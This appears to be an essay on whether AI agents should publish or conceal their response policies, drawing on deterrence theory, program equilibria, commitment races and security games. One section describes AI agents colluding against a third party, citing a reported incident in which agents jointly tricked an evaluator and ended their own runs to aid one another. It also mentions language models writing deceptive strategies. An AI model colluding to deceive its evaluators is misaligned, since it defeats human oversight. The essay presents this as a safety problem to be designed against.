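Baliga and Sjöström open their paper with Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s and none by the end of the decade, and appears to have encouraged doubt about whether he had them in both periods. Before the United States invaded in 2003, he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, and someone suggested removing all doubt. He refused because he thought this would embolden his enemies to attack.

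The American government justified the invasion of Iraq largely by the weapons it believed Iraq to have. This fits a type that the paper mentions only briefly, the "tough dove", which would leave an unarmed country alone but attack one that had weapons and might be crazy. An opportunist, by contrast, might have attacked despite the doubt, after guessing correctly that Iraq was unarmed. It is hard to know whether proof of disarmament would have stopped the invasion, since American leaders may have had other reasons for it. Still, the case shows that "deterrence by doubt" can fail against an opponent that is driven more by fear of the weapons than by the chance to attack an unarmed country.

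### From hidden weapons to a hidden rule

The model is about hiding a capability, and the closest equivalent in the quota dispute is the purchasing agent's ability to suspend access. Building a reliable suspension system costs money. A manufacturer without one may be safer if suppliers can't tell, as long as enough manufacturers do build them to make suspension a real risk.

Unlike a weapon, a rule of response costs almost nothing to write, so a manufacturer that leaves its rule vague can save only the cost of carrying it out. Inspectors in the model can verify weapons but not intentions, whereas a supplier that can read an agent's code may be able to check the rule itself. Despite these differences, the finding about mistakes carries over most easily. If some counterparts gamble when in doubt, a few will provoke an agent they would have left alone had they known its rule.

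### When nobody knows whom the response will hit

Joseph Greenberg's *The Right to Remain Silent* (2000) is more directly relevant to an agent's policy because it is about hiding a response. Greenberg argues that a player can gain by not revealing what it would do in a situation it hopes will never arise. The argument relies on people's dislike of "Knightian uncertainty", which is uncertainty they cannot put odds on.

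*Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity* (Sass, 2013) gives a numerical example. Countries A and B each choose peace or war. If both choose peace, they and a watching superpower each get 4. If either chooses war, the superpower punishes one country and supports the other without knowing which started it. The superpower gets 1 if it punishes the right country and 0 otherwise. The original payoffs for A and B are slightly uneven, but Sass notes that this does not matter, so suppose the punished country always gets 0 and the other gets 9.

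If everyone knows the odds of punishment, there is always a war. Let *p* be the chance that the superpower punishes A rather than B. A expects 9(1 − *p*) from starting a war and gets 4 from peace, so it is willing to keep the peace only if *p* is at least 5/9. B expects 9*p* from starting a war, so it is willing only if *p* is at most 4/9. No value of *p* satisfies both conditions. In the only ordinary equilibrium, the superpower punishes each country with equal probability. A and B get 4.5 each on average, and the superpower gets 0.5.

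Suppose the superpower will choose by drawing a ball from an urn of 100, and everyone knows only that between 40 and 60 of the balls are red. If the ball is red, the superpower punishes A. If both countries judge war by its worst case, A assumes 60 red balls and expects 3.6 from war, while B assumes 40 and also expects 3.6. Both prefer the 4 they get from peace, so the superpower never has to draw. Sass proves that this keeps the peace whenever the range of possible probabilities extends below 4/9 and above 5/9.

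When peace between two countries depends on each fearing that it is the likelier target, a published lottery cannot keep the peace, because both countries would know the odds. A manufacturer could use the same kind of uncertainty with two suppliers that share its rented machines, if the log shows the total overdraft but not which supplier caused it. The manufacturer could say that it will suspend one of them after any overdraft, without saying how it will choose.

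Greenberg was thinking of the talks between Israel and Egypt that the United States mediated after the 1973 war. Sass cites Henry Kissinger's memoirs for the claim that both countries feared American punishment if the talks collapsed, and that this fear helped the talks succeed. The memoirs are one participant's recollection, which is weak evidence for a theory of how states reason about unknown odds.

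The theory also makes the demanding assumption that both countries judge war by its worst case. A country that treats the unknown odds as 50–50 expects 4.5 from war and chooses it. Greenberg appeals to evidence that people dislike unknown odds, but a designer can program a supplier's agent to assume equal chances and maximise its average payoff, and the manufacturer's silence would not restrain that agent. According to Sass, the superpower must also not know in advance how it would respond. If the manufacturer privately knew which supplier it would suspend, either supplier might find out, including the one with nothing to fear.

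These authors write about states or abstract players, and none recommends ambiguity for AI agents. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) does consider AI agents, in a future where they guide national strategy. In informal trials with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, Mazarr found that even models aware of the risks of escalation could be drawn into exchanges that spiralled toward conflict. He expects agents guiding national strategy to trade dozens of moves a day, probing one another for advantage. At that pace, an agent that kept its threshold secret might face many small provocations meant to reveal it.

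## The case for publishing the policy

If a manufacturer secretly programs its purchasing agent to suspend any supplier that overdraws, suppliers will overdraw as often as before, and the manufacturer will bear the cost of suspensions that deterred nobody. A commitment can influence a counterpart only if the counterpart learns of it before acting. Kokotajlo's essay about advanced AI agents, *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), applies this to who commits first. An agent that cares only about consequences adapts to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, so committing earlier brings no advantage if the other agent hasn't heard of the commitment.

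Some invented figures show how much this knowledge can be worth. Near the end of the month, 100 hours of computing are left on the shared machines. Each firm's agent can claim them or give way. If both give way, they split the hours. If both claim, each locks the other out and both forecasts fail. Each cell gives the manufacturer's payoff in thousands of dollars, then the supplier's.

| | Supplier gives way | Supplier claims |
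|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer gives way | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Manufacturer claims | 5, 1 | −5, −5 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. If neither firm knows what the other will do, in one equilibrium each claims the hours a quarter of the time. Each then gains 2.5 on average, and they lock each other out about one month in sixteen. Suppose the manufacturer programs its agent always to claim. If the supplier doesn't know this, it still claims a quarter of the time, and the manufacturer still averages 2.5. If the supplier does know, it gives way, because gaining 1 is better than losing 5, and the manufacturer gets 5.

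According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an agent generally benefits from being able to commit, provided it uses that ability carefully. But others can exploit an agent that commits to cooperate unconditionally. A manufacturer that promised always to give way would get 1 every month. A *conditional policy*, under which an agent cooperates only with counterparts that cooperate too, avoids that weakness.

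### A disposition that others can see

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a conditional disposition to cooperate benefits the person who has it if others can recognise it. His test case was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 0 each.

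Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A "straightforward maximiser" defects whenever defecting benefits them, while a "constrained maximiser" cooperates with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. If everyone can tell which kind they are dealing with, constrained maximisers get a payoff of 2 from one another and straightforward maximisers get nothing from anybody. Straightforward maximisers do better if nobody can tell.

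Gauthier thought real people were "translucent", somewhere between transparent and opaque. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and loses 1. If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser averages *p* − *q*/2 and a straightforward one averages 1.5*q*. The constrained maximiser therefore does better if *p* is more than twice *q*. If only one person in ten is constrained, *p* must be more than six times *q*, so the first cooperators in a hostile population need to be very easy to recognise.

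The economist Robert Frank extended the argument to retaliation in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, a thief covets a briefcase worth $200. The owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to recover it, so a thief who thinks the owner is purely self-interested will feel safe stealing it. But a thief who knows the owner would be angry enough to go to court anyway leaves the briefcase alone, and the owner never has to go. Similarly, a manufacturer benefits if suppliers know that its agent will suspend access even when the suspension costs more than the stolen hours.

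Frank argued that emotions can serve as commitments because people show them involuntarily, for example by blushing, and find them hard to fake. In an experiment he ran with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance who would defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. He expected some cheats to remain because checking other people's character takes effort. If nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again.

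This evidence is about people, who have limited control over their faces and voices. A developer can give an AI agent any tone, so counterparts can infer little about what the agent will do from its friendly or stern manner. The argument applies to AI agents only if counterparts have some other way to recognise an agent's disposition.

### Declared restraint

Governments have also published promises about what they will not do. China declared in 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test, that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made the same pledge in 1982. India's 2003 nuclear doctrine includes it too, but allows nuclear retaliation against chemical or biological attacks.

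Supporters argue that these pledges calm an opponent who might otherwise attack out of fear. In the worked example with Agents A and B, B pre-empts if it puts the chance of a first strike at 20% or higher. A pledge that lowered B's estimate from 30% to 10% would therefore keep B from pre-empting, without making it any less afraid of retaliation.

The pledge has this effect only if B believes it, and states have often disbelieved one another. NATO governments gave the Soviet pledge little weight. Warsaw Pact war plans that became public after the Cold War included early nuclear strikes, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. China's promise was more credible, because most outside analysts thought that for decades it kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have slowed any surprise attack. An AI agent's promise not to strike first likewise reassures counterparts more if they can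 see that the agent is built to keep it. For example, a manufacturer could remove the software that lets its agent suspend a supplier before any overdraft, and let suppliers inspect the result.

### Programs that read each other

Two programs can read the code that will make each other's decisions, whereas two companies that inspect each other's rules and staff must still guess how the staff will apply those rules. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz built a theory on this ability to read code. In it, each player submits a program to play a game on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

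The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot. It compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets 0 at best, so neither gains by switching.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes the usual ways to obtain cooperation, such as repeating the game, linking it to other games, or adding outside rewards and penalties. CliqueBot can achieve cooperation in a single encounter without these because a player who changes its own program also changes what the other program reads. In the ordinary game, a player can switch to defection while the other's cooperation stays fixed.

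CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation" and also known as FairBot, can cooperate with a much wider range of programs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* gives its code in a few lines. DupocBot reads the other program and checks every text of up to *k* characters for a valid mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

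No opponent can exploit DupocBot. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so if DupocBot finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, the opponent will cooperate. DupocBot therefore never loses 1 by cooperating with a defector. Its search fails if the opponent always defects, and both programs get 0. It finds a short proof if the opponent always cooperates, and both get 2.

The outcome is harder to work out when two DupocBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* reports that, in presentations to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that both programs would fail to find a proof and defect.

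Both cooperate if *k* is large enough. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then the system can also prove the statement itself. "Both DupocBots cooperate" is such a statement, because if it had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate.

The proof of the theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, both programs cooperate."

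1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can then also prove that L has a proof. Putting this together with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program would find that proof and cooperate. So if L has a proof, both programs cooperate.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is L itself, which means that steps 1 and 2 are a proof of L.
4. Since L has a proof, step 2 implies that both programs cooperate.

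Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but DupocBot stops searching after *k* characters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version for limited searches, which shows that a short enough proof exists once *k* is large.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* suggests that companies might use similar reasoning, though this is a conjecture, while the result for DupocBot is a theorem. Suppose inspectors confirm that each of two firms has staff and rules that will make it cooperate once it knows the other will. The firms could then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would impose no penalties, but each firm would learn from reading it that the other will cooperate, and so would cooperate too.

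### When programs know only part of the truth

Companies seldom give each other their complete code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when each program receives only a belief about its opponent. The belief is a list of programs that the opponent might be, with a probability for each. With no transparency, the list is the same whichever program the opponent submitted. With full transparency, it gives the real program a probability of 100%. At levels in between, it gives more weight to programs that resemble the real one.

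A program then needs a rule for acting on its belief, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each one a level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, DupocBot cooperates if it assigns at least 80% probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain who they were. Suppose it assigns 85% to another DupocBot and 15% to DefectBot, which always defects. It cooperates, and loses 1 if the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, so partial information makes DupocBot exploitable.

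The experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given above and a library of eight programs, including DupocBot, DefectBot and an unconditional cooperator. The researchers varied transparency, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They also varied caution and measured resemblance in two ways, by how differently two programs behave towards the eight opponents and by how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which higher-earning programs became more common.

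Cooperation jumped at a threshold level of transparency. When beliefs reflected behaviour and caution was 0.8, a transparency of 0.47 produced only mutual-defection equilibria. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate.

| Caution | Transparency needed when beliefs reflect behaviour | Transparency needed when beliefs reflect code |
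|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Across these six levels of caution, the highest cooperation rate an equilibrium could sustain when beliefs reflected behaviour averaged about 33% at a transparency of 0.3, 67% at 0.5 and 83% at 0.7. The simulated populations reached the same rates, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled without settling and cooperated about 20% of the time.

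The thresholds come from eight short programs, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers for commercial AI agents. They also depend on Duclaux and colleagues' assumption that one program can't prove, within its own length limit, that another program's equally long search failed. Whether it can is an unsolved question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but some cautious programs also cooperated in separate ranges of low transparency, so there was no single threshold.

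One of their theorems shows the limits of selective disclosure. If each player can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees, the opponent cannot reward cooperation or punish defection. The possible outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, leaving aside players who choose their programs at random. For example, if a supplier publishes most of its agent's code but keeps the part that decides about overdrafts in a private file, the published part gives the manufacturer no reason to cooperate.

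### Bad equilibria

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when players can fully read each other's programs, because no player gains by cooperating with a program that always defects. Readable programs can also support very unequal outcomes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general result that conditional programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

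For instance, the manufacturer could submit a program that defects 60% of the time against one particular supplier program, which always cooperates with it, and defects every time against any other. If the supplier submits that program, the manufacturer averages 2.6 and the supplier averages 0.2. The supplier would get 0 by submitting any other program, so it accepts. If the supplier's program also defects against every manufacturer program except this one, the manufacturer has no reason to change either.

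Even programs that look generous can produce bad outcomes. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other if *k* is large, because a proof that both will defect would make them both defect. Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot, which had been an open problem. DupocBot defects, and CupodBot, the more trusting program, loses by cooperating.

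Experts can misread published rules too. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* describes a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection, and presents as an easy exercise the claim that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given a long enough search, it defects against everyone. In logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" is true whenever I don't cooperate. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so the program defects whatever the other program does.

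Supporters of publication can reply that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so readable programs at least add better ones. They can also cite simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, in which all 1,000 randomly chosen populations reached full cooperation under full transparency. That share fell to 97.5% when the library gained two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one named program.

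The remedy for CupodBot's problem is to change the policy before publishing it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* advises institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to first replace rules like CupodBot's with rules like DupocBot's. A manufacturer whose agent trusts suppliers until it has proof of cheating would switch to an agent that requires proof of good behaviour. The supplier stuck with 0.2 has a harder problem. It could publish a program that accepts only equal terms, but it would have to do so before the manufacturer committed to unequal ones.

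### Races to commit

In the dispute over the last 100 hours, each firm wants to be the one that always claims them. If both commit to claiming before either learns of the other's commitment, both lose 5. Kokotajlo fears that advanced AI agents will rush into such commitments. As a group, they would benefit from learning and thinking more first, but each gains by committing early enough to influence the others.

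The danger exists even when neither agent makes aggressive demands. In Kokotajlo's example, two agents each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different standards of fair division. Suppose they must divide 100 hours, and one of them can use no more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each agent 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the hours in proportion to the most each could gain, gives about 33 to the agent with the limit and 67 to the other. If each agent has committed to the standard that favours it, each will regard the other's demand as bullying and punish it.

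Kokotajlo argues that agents clever enough to bind themselves might still commit before they are wise enough to foresee this problem, because they lose something by waiting. He also expects threats to be more common among AI agents than among people, since an agent can make a devastating commitment by altering its code. He holds these claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that a commitment may be credible only if humans cannot intervene, which gives firms a reason to hand more decisions to AI agents.

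Publication contributes to the race to commit first, because a commitment that nobody could learn about would not be worth racing to make. Players can gain an advantage by committing first when they want different agreements, as they do when they divide scarce hours. But DupocBot gains nothing by committing first in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and the difficulty is trust.

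One reply is to write programs that can renegotiate. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs heading for a bad outcome can call a routine that looks for one better for both. In the quota dispute, each firm's program could claim the hours but split them if the other program also claims and contains the same routine. If both claimed, each firm would then get 3 instead of −5. A firm that committed first could no longer expect the other to give way, because the second firm would get 3 by claiming and only 1 by giving way. The firms could still disagree about which improvement to adopt, and the routine does nothing if only one program has it.

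A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, went further, arguing that an artificial superintelligence could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. This leaves a narrower claim that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

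### Rewrites and unreadable code

CliqueBot is too fragile for practical use. If one firm adds a comment to its copy of the program, the two firms' copies still behave identically but no longer match, so they defect against each other. A routine software update could end years of cooperation between two suppliers in the same way.

DupocBot solves this problem because it looks for a proof about what the other program does, which a comment does not change. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several other programs that are similarly robust, including some that cooperate with versions of themselves that have different settings. Another, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, two CIMCICs cooperate, and so do a CIMCIC and a DupocBot,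 again if their searches are long enough. Firms would therefore not have to agree on a single program.

However, they would have to write code that other programs can analyse. DupocBot defects against a program designed to cooperate if the program's code is too tangled for DupocBot to find a proof in time. The search is also slow, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Programs could save time by trying promising proofs first, and two DupocBots that began with the right one would finish in a fraction of a second. *Math for AI safety* reports an automated system that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs, using Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

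These methods work on short programs with explicit rules. Many AI agents run on neural networks, whose weights Lin and colleagues call opaque to other agents. They propose writing each agent's policy as ordinary code and having a language model interpret it. The method worked in several simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. But a language model interprets programs only approximately, so an agent that relied on its interpretation would lose DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation.

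Readable code can also be written to mislead. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read one another's code, and the models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies. Firms may also have commercial reasons to keep their code private. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code or commitment strategies may be impractical, and that agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

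### Cooperation against a third party

Cooperation between two agents can be collusion from someone else's point of view. Suppose a customer asks the manufacturer's agent and the supplier's agent to check each other's invoices for padding. Each would earn a bonus by reporting the other, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents cooperate by keeping quiet, and the customer overpays.

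Developers sometimes use one AI system to check another, and the check fails if the two collude. Duclaux and colleagues mainly have this kind of case in mind. They cite reports on the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. Agents might collude more easily if they knew more about one another, as the experiments with eight programs suggest, but the experiments do not show that this explains the incident.

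Designers can respond by choosing who learns what about an agent. Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as a design choice and conclude that safety may require limits on what agents can find out about one another. For example, a manufacturer could publish how its agent responds to overdrafts but hide its invoice checker's code from the agents whose invoices it checks. Publishing a policy to everyone also lets the customer read it and reject an agent that rewards silence. This protects the customer only if the customer can work out what two published programs will do together, and most of the computer scientists who tried this with a pair of DupocBots got it wrong.

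## The case for publishing the rule and withholding the rest

A sensible supplier's agent will neither overdraw nor panic if it knows that, under the manufacturer's policy, overdrafts lose money on average and a month without one never brings a penalty. The manufacturer can publish both facts without revealing which overdrafts its agent will audit next, how the agent detects them, or how many audits it could run in a bad month, since those details would mainly help a dishonest supplier.

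On this intermediate view, counterparts should never have to guess the rule, because wrong guesses lead to conflicts that neither side wanted. But the designer has no duty to help anyone get around the rule. Airport police work roughly this way, and game theorists have studied their methods in detail.

### Known odds, secret rosters

In a *Stackelberg security game*, a defender has too few guards to cover every target and chooses how often to guard each one. The attacker learns these odds and then picks a target, without knowing where the guards are that day. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) compared these games with ones in which the attacker cannot see the odds. At the time, police at Los Angeles International Airport used the model to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals used it to assign marshals to flights.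 In these uses, as Korzhyk and colleagues describe them, the odds are public in the sense that an attacker can learn them through patient surveillance.

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier share a fast machine and a slow one. Each night, the supplier's agent can overdraw on one machine, and the purchasing agent has time to audit only one. Using invented figures, suppose also that an unaudited overdraft gains the supplier 6 on the fast machine or 2 on the slow one, and the manufacturer loses the same amount. If the purchasing agent audits the overdrawn machine, the supplier loses 2 and the manufacturer loses nothing.

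Let *c* be the chance that the agent audits the fast machine. The supplier expects 6(1 − *c*) − 2*c*, or 6 − 8*c*, from overdrawing on the fast machine, and 2*c* − 2(1 − *c*), or 4*c* − 2, from overdrawing on the slow one. The two are equal when *c* is 2/3, so if the manufacturer publishes a slightly higher chance, the supplier chooses the slow machine, where it does less harm.

| What the supplier knows | How often the agent audits the fast machine | Where the supplier overdraws | Manufacturer's average loss |
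|---|---|---|---|
| The odds | Just over two nights in three | Slow machine | 1.33 |
| The odds and tonight's roster | Just over two nights in three | Whichever machine has no audit | 3.33 |
| Neither, but it reasons correctly | Two nights in three | Fast machine one night in four | 1.5 |
| That the agent never varies | Every night | Slow machine | 2 |

A leaked roster more than doubles the manufacturer's loss, while publishing the odds slightly reduces it. A higher penalty would reduce it more. If the supplier lost 4 when caught, the agent could audit the fast machine five nights in eight, and the supplier would lose an average of 0.25 by overdrawing either machine. A supplier that knew the odds would then overdraw neither machine.

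### If the counterpart is not watching

In theory, a defender who publishes its odds does at least as well as in any equilibrium where the attacker can't see them, because it could always publish the odds it would have used in secret. But a small game from Korzhyk and colleagues shows that the best odds to publish may be a poor choice if nobody reads them. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

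| | Follower picks *c* | Follower picks *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader picks *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from *a* than from *b*. A follower that can't see the leader's policy therefore expects *a* and picks *c*, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead publishes a policy of picking *a* or *b* with equal probability, the follower expects 0.5 from either reply. Making *b* slightly more likely would lead the follower to prefer *d*, and the leader would then get about 2.5. If the follower never learned of the policy and picked *c*, the leader would get only 0.5.

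In a large class of security games, the defender can use the same odds whether or not the attacker can see them. These are games in which the attacker strikes only one target, and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in these games the best odds to publish are also a best reply to an attacker who cannot see them but plays an equilibrium strategy. In both cases, the defender keeps the attacker's best available gain as low as possible. The two-machine example belongs to this class, so the agent audits the fast machine about two nights in three whether or not the attacker can see the odds.

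Airport checkpoints meet the condition about guards, but air marshals do not, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. Korzhyk and colleagues generated random games with ten targets and restrictions like the marshals'. In fewer than 6% of these games, the published odds did not suit a defender whom the attacker could not observe. This mismatch was far more common when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once.

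One of their examples has one guard, three targets and an attacker who strikes two of them. The defender loses 11 if the first target is struck, or 10 if the guard is there. The defender loses 3 if either of the others is struck, or nothing if the guard is there. If the attacker can see the odds of each target being guarded, the defender guards the first target two days in three. The guard reduces the loss there by only 1, but the attacker moves to the other two targets, and the average loss is 5. If the attacker can't see the odds, guarding the first target doesn't deter a strike on it, so the defender guards only the other two. The attacker always strikes the first target, and the average loss is 12.5. A supplier's agent that can overdraw on several machines in one night resembles this attacker, so the manufacturer may have more to gain from publishing its audit policy.

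Publishing the odds also leaves less room for misreading. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to know what the defender wants only if it can't see the odds and has to work them out. A supplier's agent that reads "two nights in three" doesn't need to guess how much the manufacturer minds losing computing time.

### Hiding strength from an enemy

A defender can also hide how many guards it has. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) compares this secrecy with public commitment. In their model, the police can put some officers in plain clothes but cannot display more officers than they have.

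Their example has three districts. The police have one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the rest. An attacker who strikes an unguarded district gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and one who strikes a guarded district gains nothing. The police lose whatever the attacker gains. With one unit, they split their time evenly between A and B and lose 6 on average. With two units on display, they cover A and B seven-eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, and lose 1.5 on average wherever the attacker strikes.

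Suppose the police hide one unit on the days when they have two. The attacker sees one unit and cannot tell a strong day from a weak one. A strike on A or B gains 6 on average on a weak day and nothing on a strong day, when the units cover both districts. The average across strong and weak days is 3, which is more than the 2 from C, so the attacker strikes A or B. The police lose nothing on strong days, compared with 1.5 if they had shown both units.

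The result reverses if the police gain 8 by catching the attacker in C, because they then want the strike to happen there. With two units on display and the same odds as before, the attacker is indifferent between the districts and so willing to strike C. The police catch the attacker a quarter of the time and average 0.5, whereas hiding a unit still gives them 0.

Guo and colleagues prove that secrecy is at least as good for the police as public commitment whenever one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. They also prove that if the possible numbers of units are close together, secrecy has an equilibrium that is no better than commitment. They rated the conflict between the two sides' interests from 0 (unrelated payoffs) to 1 (exact opposition). In random games with 20 targets and ratings between 0.8 and 1, secrecy did better on average only above about 0.93.

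Trading partners' interests are seldom that opposed, since suspending access hurts both. This suggests that a manufacturer should show suppliers its full capacity to audit and save concealment for outright thieves. The inference is loose, because these games are about where to put guards and don't involve retaliation.

### Rules that people adapt to

Loan applicants who know how a bank scores them may take out extra credit cards to raise their scores, without becoming more likely to repay. *Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules that people adapt to in this way. The rule-setter wants to judge people correctly, and the people want a favourable decision. Unlike the attacker in a security game, they don't necessarily want to harm anyone.

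Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, asked whether a rule-setter that picks its rule at random should reveal which rule it drew. Applicants arrive one at a time, chosen by an adversary who knows only the odds of each rule. If the applicants also know only the odds, the rule-setter may keep making more mistakes than the best fixed rule, at a rate that never falls. If each applicant sees the chosen rule before responding, the rule-setter can bring its average excess of mistakes down towards zero.

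Letting people see the result of a random draw, and not just its odds, can help. Suppose a bank accepts one of ten documents as proof of income and draws a new one for each applicant. Honest applicants can obtain any of the ten, but each fraudster can forge only one. If applicants see which document the bank has drawn, all the honest ones bring it, and with equal odds a fraudster succeeds one time in ten. If they see only the odds, each honest applicant brings the document most likely to be drawn. With equal odds, the bank then turns away nine honest applicants in ten. If it gives one document a 50% chance, it turns away half the honest applicants and accepts half the fraudsters who can forge that document. Whatever odds the bank sets, if applicants see only those odds, it misjudges either honest applicants or fraudsters who can forge the most likely document at least half the time.

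This qualifies the advice to publish the odds and hide the draw. Hiding the draw hinders people who are trying to comply as well as people choosing where to strike. Suppose the manufacturer excuses an accidental overdraft if the supplier files the right kind of crash report, and varies the kind to make forgery harder. Its agent should say which kind it requires this time, but still not which machine it will audit tonight.

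*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* examines a rule-setter that privately chooses a rule, then publishes a set of possible rules that must include it, without giving odds. For example, a firm announces that its job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at both need no preparation, while those good at only one have to study the other or risk failing. The model assumes that people plan for the worst case, so they change their behaviour only if the change would satisfy every rule in the set. A wider set discourages more attempts to game the rule, but also discourages qualified people from making the effort to pass. The best set is therefore usually somewhere between the single true rule and complete opacity.

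The paper also finds that keeping only the threshold ambiguous has a limited effect, because someone who plans for the worst will aim for the strictest threshold in the range. This gives the manufacturer a reason to be vague about what its agent will audit rather than about the 50-hour threshold. If the manufacturer says it will check either the usage log or the job scripts, a cautious supplier has to keep both in order. A supplier's agent that maximises its average payoff might still risk neglecting one. These models measure how accurately a system judges people, so they leave out the harm done by a mistaken retaliation.

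### Disclosure on condition

Disclosing some private information would prevent a conflict but also give the counterpart a way to do harm. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers to divide it, and Country 2 accepts or goes to war. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong. If the army is strong, Country 2 could prove it by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack.

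Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 in a war whoever wins, and Country 2 wins 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. A strong Country 2 then expects 0.6 from war and a weak one expects 0.2, and each accepts any offer at least that good. Country 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that the army is weak. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when the army is weak and gets 0.2 from a war when the army is strong, an average of 0.68. If it offers 0.6, both types accept and it keeps 0.4. So Country 1 offers 0.2, and a strong Country 2 fights. Letting inspectors in would prove Country 2's strength and raise the offer to 0.6, but that is no better than what it expects from war, and the inspection would expose its weak point. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out.

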